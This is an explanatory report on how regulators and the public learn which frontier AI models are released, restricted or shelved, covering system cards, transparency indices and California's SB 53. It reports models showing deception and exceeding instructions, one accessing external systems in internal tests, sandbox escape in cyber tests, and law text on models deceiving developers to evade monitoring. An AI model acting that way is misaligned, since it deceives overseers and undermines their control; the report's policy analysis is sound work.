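# How regulators, researchers and the public can see which frontier AI models are released, restricted or withheld

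## What a release decision is and what an outsider needs to know about it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The few companies that build such models decide whether to sell each one to everybody, offer it to a few customers, keep it for their own staff or shelve it. These choices are release decisions, and governments now make some of them too. People outside the companies learn of them from company publications, legally required reports, government reviews, independent tests, public lists and the press.

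Outsiders sometimes learn of a release decision from the press before the company announces it. On 28 September 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the report later that day (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a readiness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Outsiders cannot know whether OpenAI would have announced the decision without the newspaper's report. It might have, as it had volunteered information about the model before. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber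 capability under the company's own rules.

### From training to release

A model starts as a training run, in which thousands of chips adjust a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. For language models a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights that the model uses for each token (a word or a piece of one) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Two trillion weights and 25 trillion tokens give 6 × (2 × 10^12) × (2.5 × 10^13), or 3 × 10^26 operations. Later rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and its scores steer the adjustments, add to the total.

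Lawmakers like training compute because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test, so some laws set thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. It is a crude measure of danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, calls such thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advises lawmakers to be ready to replace the metric itself as well as its value.

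Once a model works, the developer's own staff usually get it first, to write code or run experiments, which is called internal deployment. A model can cause trouble before it is released. During internal cyber tests, one of OpenAI's models accessed external systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Bommasani and colleagues draw a comparison with biosecurity, where rules cover research inside a laboratory whether or not anything leaves it.

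Outside the company there are three further steps. Under restricted access, selected organisations, such as security firms or a government institute, can use the model. Under general release, anyone who signs up can use it through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. With open weights, anyone can download the model and run it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, uses a coarser scheme, with one heading each for research, internal deployment and external deployment. External deployment would cover both a pilot with ten partners and a product with a billion users. Models can also skip steps, and different versions of one model can be at different steps at the same time.

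A developer can also delay, shelve, suspend or withdraw a model. A delay postpones a planned step, which can be training as well as release. eWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. Shelving a model means dropping its release, though the developer's staff may go on using it. A suspension cuts off existing users temporarily, and a withdrawal does so permanently. Neither has much effect on open weights, because people who have downloaded them keep their copies.

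### The rules and the paperwork behind a decision

Most of the large developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which test results require which safeguards and which require a halt. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into tiers. A model reaches the top tier for cyber offence if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI then assesses the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If that risk exceeds the acceptable level, the company does not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce the risk to that level. Otherwise, the company may approve the model for further development, internal use and deployment, and it records its justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

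That justification is close to what an outsider would most like to read. Test scores alone would not replace it, because an outsider who had every score still couldn't derive the decision from them. OpenAI describes deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold as a holistic judgment on all the evidence, and it has treated models as having crossed one when it could not rule that out.

An outsider also needs to know who makes that judgment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI keeps this older policy alongside the newer one, but it was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, so these roles may have changed.

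The other basic document is the system card, in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, covers training data, attempts to get round the safeguards, false statements and deception of users, among other topics. It includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an independent testing group. The card is more than 70 pages long, but its section on internal deployment fits on page 7. Other developers publish less, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found the adoption of such cards uneven. Because developers normally publish the card at release, a model that stays inside the company may never get one.

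### Five questions

A full record of a release decision would answer five questions.

1. Which model is it, and which version?
2. Who can use it?
3. Since when?
4. Who decided?
5. On what grounds?

The first is harder to establish than it looks because the records use overlapping names. OpenAI's August statement concerned "Astra", the September system card describes GPT-6 Astra, and the shelved model was GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray quotes OpenAI's earlier praise of the Astra model without a version number. Anyone who matched these records by name would attribute one model's test results to another, or conclude that OpenAI had released and shelved the same model within a month.

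Questions two and three belong together because a statement about who can use a model is true only as of a particular date. A model usually has several relevant dates, and access may begin on a different day from the announcement.

The fourth question is who made the decision. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI with probably choosing well, but objects that a private company should not be the one to choose whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. One could reply that OpenAI had run the tests and would have had to answer for the product. A record of the outcome and the reasons would not help settle this disagreement unless it also identified who decided. Naming only "OpenAI" is incomplete when an advisory group, the executives and a board committee each have a part in the decision.

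The grounds for a release decision are the company's stated reasons and the evidence for them. Jain named the kind of failure. A full record would add the tests, the model's scores, the scores of earlier models and the level the company requires. It would still omit any reasons the company did not state, which might be that the model was too expensive to run or too weak compared with a rival's. Outsiders can check evidence far more easily than motives.

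### Who needs which answers

A regulator needs to learn about models before their release, while it can still act, and about some that will never be released. It also needs details that nobody would publish, such as where the weights are stored and who can access them.

An outside evaluator needs long and deep enough access to the model to test it properly, and some assurance that the tested version is the one customers get. Anyone reading the findings needs to know the terms of the evaluation. Bommasani and colleagues ask how long the access lasted, how deep it was, whether the developer paid for the work and whether the evaluator was free to disclose the results.

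Academics can often wait months for information, but they need the same facts in the same form across companies and years, with version names that don't change. A member of the public needs only to know whether the product has changed, what it is unsafe for, and why a model in the news is unavailable.

Researchers disagree about how much of this should be public. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), written by researchers at universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind, proposes that developers report to governments, other developers and independent experts. The public is not among the recipients. Only governments would receive the details of development and deployment, including the architecture, data and compute of planned training runs. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would go to all three groups, but a developer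 would have to contribute information before it could receive any. Bommasani and colleagues want policy to favour public disclosure in many cases, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm and governments have few people to look for it.

The two positions are closer when one considers exactly what the developer would disclose. For a model already on sale, disclosing the version, who can use it, the relevant dates and who made the decision would help neither a competitor nor an attacker. The reasons for the decision are more sensitive, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself be dangerous. For an unreleased model, even saying which model it is can be sensitive, because Kolt and colleagues count descriptions of new models among the commercial information that reporting might expose.

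### Why the developer knows more

A developer has the training records, failed versions, internal test results and logs of what users do. It also knows when an unreleased model exists, which an outsider needs to know before asking anything else about the model. The developer chooses when to disclose this information, unless a law sets a deadline or somebody leaks it.

Developers have voluntarily shared little about their models. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 large developers on their public disclosures. The average scores were 34% for training data, 31% for the mitigation of risks and 15% for the effects of models once in use. The index relied on reports that the developers themselves submitted, so the scores depend partly on how accurate those reports were.

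The same study cites the oil industry, where ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company told the public that the science was uncertain. This shows that a company can hold good evidence about its own product for years while its public statements contradict that evidence. It does not show that AI developers are doing anything similar.

Bommasani and colleagues doubt, however, that developers can fully understand the risks of their models on their own, and they value outside testers for their numbers, variety and independence. OpenAI itself treats the abilities found in a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. An honest developer could therefore still give a wrong answer to the fifth question.

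### The first attempts at reporting

The AI Incident Database, a public collection established by the non-profit Partnership on AI, held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote in 2024. All of them concerned tangible harm from systems already in use. The database did not cover near misses or risks foreseen in unreleased models. Kolt and colleagues proposed filling this gap with test results from before and after deployment, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards.

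Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that developers might report false or incomplete information, by accident or on purpose, and that a duty to disclose safety test results might deter some of them from testing rigorously. They suggest protection from liability for developers who report, and penalties and independent auditors against misreporting. For a voluntary scheme, they also suggest a deposit that each developer gets back gradually as it takes part in good faith. The protection and the penalties are in tension, and much would depend on how a law distinguished an honest report of a bad result from a false or incomplete report. The proposal also does not ask developers to report a decision to shelve a model, so a government that received the test results could only guess at that decision.

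The United States already had a reporting duty at the time. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the federal government about their training of powerful models, who owned and held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The duty initially applied above 10^26 operations of training compute, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. Because it applied to training, it could cover models that were never released to customers. Kolt and colleagues noted that the order left the exact content of the reports open. President Trump ended the duty when he revoked the order in January 2025.

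### An invented example: Model X

Real cases have missing dates and disputed facts, which makes it hard to tell what a given law or registry would have caught. Model X is hypothetical, so all the facts about it are known. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue trained it with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the higher of the two legal thresholds. All the dates in the example fall in one year.

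| Date | What happens | Who can use Model X |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Training ends | Nobody yet |
| 20 January | Internal deployment begins | The company's staff |
| 1 April | Restricted access begins | Staff and 40 partners |
| 1 June | General release | The public |
| 1 September | The company shelves a stronger variant | The public, as before |

Anyone who relies on release announcements first hears of Model X on 1 June, more than four months after the staff began to use it. The 40 partners know about it in April and May, and any of them might disclose it unless their contracts forbid it. Customers can't observe any change on 1 September, because Model X stays on sale and no product disappears.

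## What developers publish when they release a model

When a large developer releases a model, it usually publishes an announcement and a system card and adds an entry to its release notes. Its safety framework and usage policy are normally online already. A retirement notice comes months or years later, when the company is about to switch the model off. The table compares these six documents on the five questions about a release decision.

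| Document | Which model? | Who can use it? | Since when? | Who decided? | On what grounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Product name | Yes, in outline | Launch date | The company as a whole | Mostly benefits, some safety results |
| System card | Yes, sometimes several models | Partly | Publication date | Seldom | The fullest account |
| Safety framework | No | No | No | Roles only | Rules for all models |
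| Usage policy | Usually all models | Banned users and uses | No | No | No |
| Release notes | Yes, often by version | Partly | Yes | No | Seldom |
| Retirement notice | Yes, by version | Who loses access | End date only | No | Seldom |

Announcements are the quickest way to find out who can use a model, but they can be vague about dates. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that "a limited set of organizations" would get the model that day, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get it "over the coming days". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed, but ordinary customers probably got access a few days after that date.

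Names can also mislead. Anthropic, another leading developer, offers a single model under two names. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos through a verification programme. Conversely, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated Astra "High" for its ability to improve AI systems and placed Sol below that level.

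Outsiders can hold a company to the rules in its safety framework, although the framework does not describe any particular model. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the frameworks set conditions for halting a deployment. The frameworks of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA did not, so outsiders could not accuse these companies of breaching such a condition when they released a model.

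*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that all 13 developers it scored published a change log and a list of permitted and prohibited uses. At least six, including Meta and xAI, had no public protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it harder to tell whether an old document describes the model now on sale. Change logs also omit any changes that developers make without announcing them.

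In the hypothetical case of Model X, the company would publish most of these documents around 1 June, the day of general release. Outsiders would see that staff had been using the model since 20 January only if the company put that date in the card, and the company might never publish a card for the variant it shelved in September.

### From test results to release: GPT-6 Astra

A system card contains three kinds of claims. Some are measurements, where the developer reports the result of a test it ran. Others are judgments, such as the developer's decision that its results cross a threshold. The rest are assertions, with neither a result nor an argument for the reader to examine. The material OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 contains all three.

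OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes two further results from expert-led tests. The model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser, combined several weaknesses to escape the browser's sandbox (the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer) and ran commands on the underlying machine. It also combined flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary account to root access, which means full control. Outsiders would struggle to repeat these tests because they would need the same targets, tools and version of the model.

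OpenAI judged from these results that Astra had reached "Critical", its top tier. That tier concerns many well-defended systems, so OpenAI had to generalise from the two expert-led results, which cover one browser and one operating system. Its judgment is plausible. A company has little reason to exaggerate a danger that obliges it to add safeguards, although a Critical rating is also good advertising for a model's abilities.

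OpenAI's account of its response relies more on assertion. The company said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, but outsiders could not observe the pause. It also said it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. The card has sections on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads), but these general tests are only indirect evidence about protection against cyberattacks.

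Finally, OpenAI had to decide that the remaining risk was acceptable. No test could settle this, because there is no agreed formula for turning a rate of successful jailbreaks into the probability of a serious attack, and no agreement on how high a probability is tolerable.

The card also makes claims about alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developer and users intend. On the launch page, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model. That judgment is based partly on measurements from a new test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Astra did so in 0% of cases and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 48%. The Sol figure is for a version without production safeguards, so it does not show how often the product customers used would have overstepped.

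Six days after the release, OpenAI amended this part of the card to clarify which tests it had constructed after training and how a "honeypot" test, which offers the model bait, related to the training. These details matter because a perfect score on a test that resembles the training material is weaker evidence than a perfect score on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. People who read the card before the amendment, when interest was presumably highest, did not see these qualifications.

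Outsiders can at least dispute a judgment once a company has published it, and a detailed card gives them much more to dispute than a bare assertion that the model is safe. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) went through Anthropic's November card section by section and objected strongly to its treatment of one of the risks from AI autonomy.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

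Wan and colleagues compare companies' disclosures by scoring each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it discloses the stages of a model's release. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use after release.

The team scored each company on its flagship model. Seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, submitted reports on themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team searched public material with the help of an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then had a week to give a first response, and the exchanges that followed raised the average score by almost ten points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into answering the team.

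The companies' average score on the index was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Google scored 41 and OpenAI 35.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but much of the apparent fall may come from changes in the index. The team kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged. It adapted 36, often making them stricter, and wrote 55 new ones. It also scored four companies for the first time, and the number of companies that submitted their own reports halved from 14 to 7. Stanford University (2025) advises readers to keep the changed criteria in mind. Some of the decline was real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

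Companies did comparatively well on release, averaging 69% over eight indicators. Nine of the 13 disclosed their model's main distribution channels, and seven disclosed the stages of its release. Google received credit for disclosing stages by writing that deployment "may start with testing internally", then move to trusted outside testers and a small share of users. This describes a general practice and doesn't show which stage a particular Gemini model had reached on a particular day. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave anyone specialised access and roughly how many users had it, which outsiders would need to know about restricted access.

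Companies averaged 25% on usage data, and none gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. Anthropic did better than most because it published an analysis of a million consumer conversations. IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, said they lacked important information because their customers ran the models. Without these figures, outsiders can learn that a model is on general release but not even roughly how many people use it.

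The findings on risk are the most relevant to the reasons for releasing a model. Twelve companies published the results of capability tests, which help to sell a model. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. Three disclosed how well their safeguards worked.

The 2025 edition appears to be the latest. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026, so citations to "Wan et al. (2026)" refer to the same scores.

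### Late, missing and thin documents

Three releases in 2025 made the timing of system cards a public issue. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a model card, its name for a system card. The company told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model was generally available. Within a week, people with free accounts could use the model. Google published a short card on 16 April, three weeks after the first release.

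OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 and told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. In July, Elon Musk's company xAI also released a model without a card, Grok 4, which it presented as the most intelligent in the world. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a card with results on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

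The late cards show that Google and xAI were willing to let the public use a model before publishing the safety case for it, although none of these cases shows that a company skipped its tests. Google explained its delay by calling its model "experimental", which described the company's intentions better than it described who could use the model. GPT-4.1 raises a different problem. If only frontier models need cards and developers decide which models count as frontier, a developer can avoid publishing a card by not calling its model frontier.

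OpenAI has since published cards for modest releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update to two existing models, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a later variant, GPT-6.1 Terra. Google published a card when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and xAI did the same for Grok 4.1 that month. Since January 2026, California law has required developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, so failing to publish one may now be illegal.

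Cards can also lack detail. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz reviewed an OpenAI card from earlier in 2026 and called it "stingy" compared with Anthropic's very long ones. Length is at best a rough guide to how much a developer has disclosed, because a card may rely on work reported elsewhere. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases part of its risk judgment on Opus 5 being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. A reader who wants the full grounds for that judgment has to find the Fable 5 card and check that the comparison holds.

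Anthropic had a formal rule for such cases in 2025. According to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, its policy called for new tests if a model was "notably more capable", which meant a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), or if six months' worth of improvements had accumulated. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but Anthropic ran some automated tests voluntarily. Without the six-month condition, a company could make many small improvements without ever having to run a full set of tests.

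### The version tested and the version released

Even a detailed model card published on time may describe a version of the model that customers never use. Thorough tests take weeks, and the developer keeps changing the model and its safeguards in the meantime, sometimes because of what the testers find.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually clear timeline of testing before a release. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, got access to the model on 26 October and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

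SecureBio tested several variants of the same model. One had all the product's safeguards. Another lacked the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous biological content, so that testers could see whether the model itself would refuse. A third, which OpenAI did not release, had no biological safeguards, so that testers could see what the model was capable of. If SecureBio had tested only the product, a working classifier would have hidden a weakness in the model.

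An early variant without classifiers rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening. SecureBio reported this weakness to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full safeguards refused these requests throughout.

SecureBio's account gives the dates and configurations behind its results. Readers need these details because the first result alone could wrongly suggest that OpenAI released a model with a missing safeguard, while the last doesn't show that an inner layer of protection had failed three weeks before launch. Outsiders still have to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the launch candidate and the product were the same.

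Developers can mix up versions themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model with two levels of safeguards, so a test of dangerous requests could give different results at each level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had "Mythos" in several figures where it should have had "Fable". Anthropic corrected the figures two days after publication and recorded the correction in a change log, where it also noted that an earlier text of the card had described the initial version of one set of safeguards.

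### Evaluation Cards

A standard record for each test would make such confusion less likely. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that combines information about the benchmark, the test run and the model. Its framework covers a test's design, preparation, execution, publication and maintenance.

The proposal replaces a single score with a path of up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite of several benchmarks, the benchmark itself, a subset of its questions and the scoring rule. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" becomes a statement about the accuracy that the firm Artificial Analysis reported for GPT-5 on the advanced questions of MATH-500, a version of the MATH benchmark. The system then flags missing settings and incomplete documentation, and indicates whether the developer or someone else reported the score and whether different reports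 of it are comparable.

Reuel and colleagues have applied this to more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring path. Where a developer and an outside party had reported the same test, the developers had supplied none of these settings and the outside parties 16.6% of them. Only one party had reported any result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had published the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold just over half the time, so a single score in a system card is less reliable than its decimal places suggest.

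The proposed standard would require nothing of developers. Reuel and colleagues made it permissive, so that a partly filled card is still useful, because earlier forms and checklists were little used. They also automatically fill in what they can from published sources. These choices make adoption easier, but a developer can leave the most revealing fields blank.

The system also matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613". This helps bring scattered results together but needs care, since "gpt-4-0613" refers to one dated version and "gpt-4" may have referred to several. The cards cover only tests, so they would better support the measured claims in a system card but would not settle whether the risk is acceptable.

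### The case for leaving things out

Developers withhold some information to protect commercial secrets, but they also have good reason to withhold details that would help attackers, such as the steps Astra took to break out of the browser. According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic and Google cite security when they decline to disclose certain items. Among the companies that declined to take part in the index, one said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, and a third said it was too busy.

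Some of developers' reasons for withholding information are less public-spirited. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that disclosing risks could increase a company's liability. Readers can't tell whether an omission was prudent or merely convenient. If a test is missing from a card, the result may have been dangerous to publish or embarrassing, or the developer may never have run the test.

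Comparing companies gives limited evidence of whether competition and security explain what developers withhold. IBM scored 95 points, so a developer can disclose nearly everything on the list. But IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite 3 models at $10 million, and a company with a small model has fewer dangerous details to protect. Anthropic and OpenAI are easier to compare because they build similar models and compete for the same customers. With two exceptions, Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did, and it scored 11 points more. Competition and security alone are unlikely to explain why OpenAI withheld information that Anthropic disclosed, unless OpenAI has secrets of a kind that Anthropic lacks.

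The index contains a partial remedy. Wan and colleagues give a company the point if it says it lacks a piece of information and names the party that has it. Developers could treat sensitive results the same way, by listing every test they ran, marking the results they withhold and giving the reason for each. Readers could then count the omissions, but they would still need someone with access to the results to judge which omissions were prudent.

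## Reports required by California and New York

Before 2026, developers could choose whether to publish most of their safety documents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, made some of this disclosure compulsory from 1 January 2026. It requires developers to report on their models, but they don't need the state's permission to release one. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

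### Who must report, and when a model counts as deployed

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so an older model can cross the threshold if its developer trains it further.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish or submit summaries of their risk assessments. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue could therefore train a model at ten times the threshold and have to publish little more than its release date, languages and intended uses.

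Under this numerical test, a developer can't simply declare that a model is not frontier, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their training compute, so outsiders usually can't check whether a model meets the threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027, and must consider, among other things, whether people outside a company could verify that the law covers it.

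The act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A company's own staff are not a third party, so purely internal use does not count as deployment. Restricted access normally does, because the definition sets no minimum number of users.

The one exception is that giving a model to a third party does not count as deployment if the main purpose is for that party to help develop or evaluate it. A company can therefore send a model to a government institute for testing without publishing anything. The exception is harder to apply to a pilot in which security firms use a model on their own systems and send back comments, because the firms are both benefiting from the model and helping to evaluate it. The company makes the first judgment about which purpose is the main one.

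Most of the risk reporting concerns catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
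- the model carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 does not require a company to assess whether its model gives bad medical advice or invents legal cases, though either may be an excellent reason to withhold the model.

### The three kinds of report

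| | Transparency report | Internal-use summary | Incident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must file | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Trigger | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Discovery of a critical safety incident |
| Deadline | By the time of deployment | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
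| Recipient | The public, through the developer's website | Office of Emergency Services | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
| Redactions | Allowed on listed grounds | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| What the public sees | The report, less redactions | Nothing | An anonymised annual summary |

Every transparency report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

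Such a report would answer some of the five questions about a release decision. It identifies the model, gives a date and includes some of the reasons for the decision. The developer need not disclose how many people have access or who approved the release. SB 53 sets no minimum length or level of detail for the summaries, so a developer could summarize months of testing in a few sentences.

Developers may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This resembles the remedy of listing withheld results and giving reasons. However, the rule covers only material removed from a document, so it doesn't require a developer to explain why it never included a test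 in its summary.

Developers send the internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, through the confidential portal introduced in the agency's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Only Cal OES staff with a specific need to know may read them, and they are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists can't obtain them by request. An earlier version of the bill would have made assessments of internal models public. Late amendments replaced those public assessments with confidential summaries, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

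The duty to send a summary of "any assessment" is also weaker than a duty to assess every model. A large developer's framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, and the developer must follow its framework. But the developer writes the framework, so it could promise an assessment only for models that staff use extensively. A model used by twenty researchers might then never appear in a summary.

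Incident reports cover four kinds of event. Three of them require actual harm:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and death or bodily injury results.

The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

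The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it was connected with internal use. The report does not have to name the model. Members of the public can also file reports. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state agencies, but the public can't request them. The legislature's stated reason is that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

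From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. No equivalent report covers the internal-use summaries, so the public will not see even aggregated information from them.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. As written, neither ban is limited to formal reports, so both could apply to a blog post. The law exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

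The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. It applies to false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents and breaches of a developer's own framework. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers. SB 53 also forbids smaller developers to mislead the public, but it sets no penalty of its own for doing so.

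The framework is a fourth document. A large developer must publish it, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, so outsiders can read the procedure even when they can't see the decision.

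### Model X in California

The company behind Model X is a large frontier developer, assuming its revenue was also above $500 million in the previous year. Its safety framework must already be online when the example begins.

Training ends on 10 January, and the company files nothing because SB 53 does not require it to register or to announce a training run. It became a frontier developer when it began the run, or earlier if it had already built a frontier model.

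On 20 January, the staff begin to use Model X. This is not deployment, so the company publishes nothing. If it has assessed the catastrophic risk from this use, it must send Cal OES a summary on its next reporting date. For a company that reports at the end of each quarter, that would be 31 March, so staff could use the model for ten weeks before anyone in the state government heard of it. The delay could be longer if the company reports less often.

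On 1 April, 40 partners get access to Model X. If they use it for their own work, the company has deployed it and must publish a transparency report on its website by that day, two months before the launch announcement. If the company treats the partners mainly as evaluators, it can wait until June. The company's choice of label for the pilot therefore determines whether the public learns of the model in April, although the Attorney General could challenge that label.

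On 1 June, anyone can sign up. This is the largest change in who can use Model X, but it may not require a new report. The developer must publish one when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and Model X may be neither by then. The developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. If the 1 June version is essentially the one the partners had, the April report is sufficient, and it may list the April date as the release date. Researchers who compile release dates from transparency reports would then list Model X as released two months before most people could use it.

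On 1 September, the company cancels the release of the stronger variant. It has not deployed the variant, so it does not have to publish a transparency report. Cancelling a release is not a critical safety incident either. If the company cancelled because the variant deceived its testers, the deception is exempt if the test was designed to elicit it. Otherwise, it counts as an incident only if it subverts controls and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If staff had been using the variant, a confidential summary at the end of September might describe the risk of that use, but the company would not have to mention the cancelled release.

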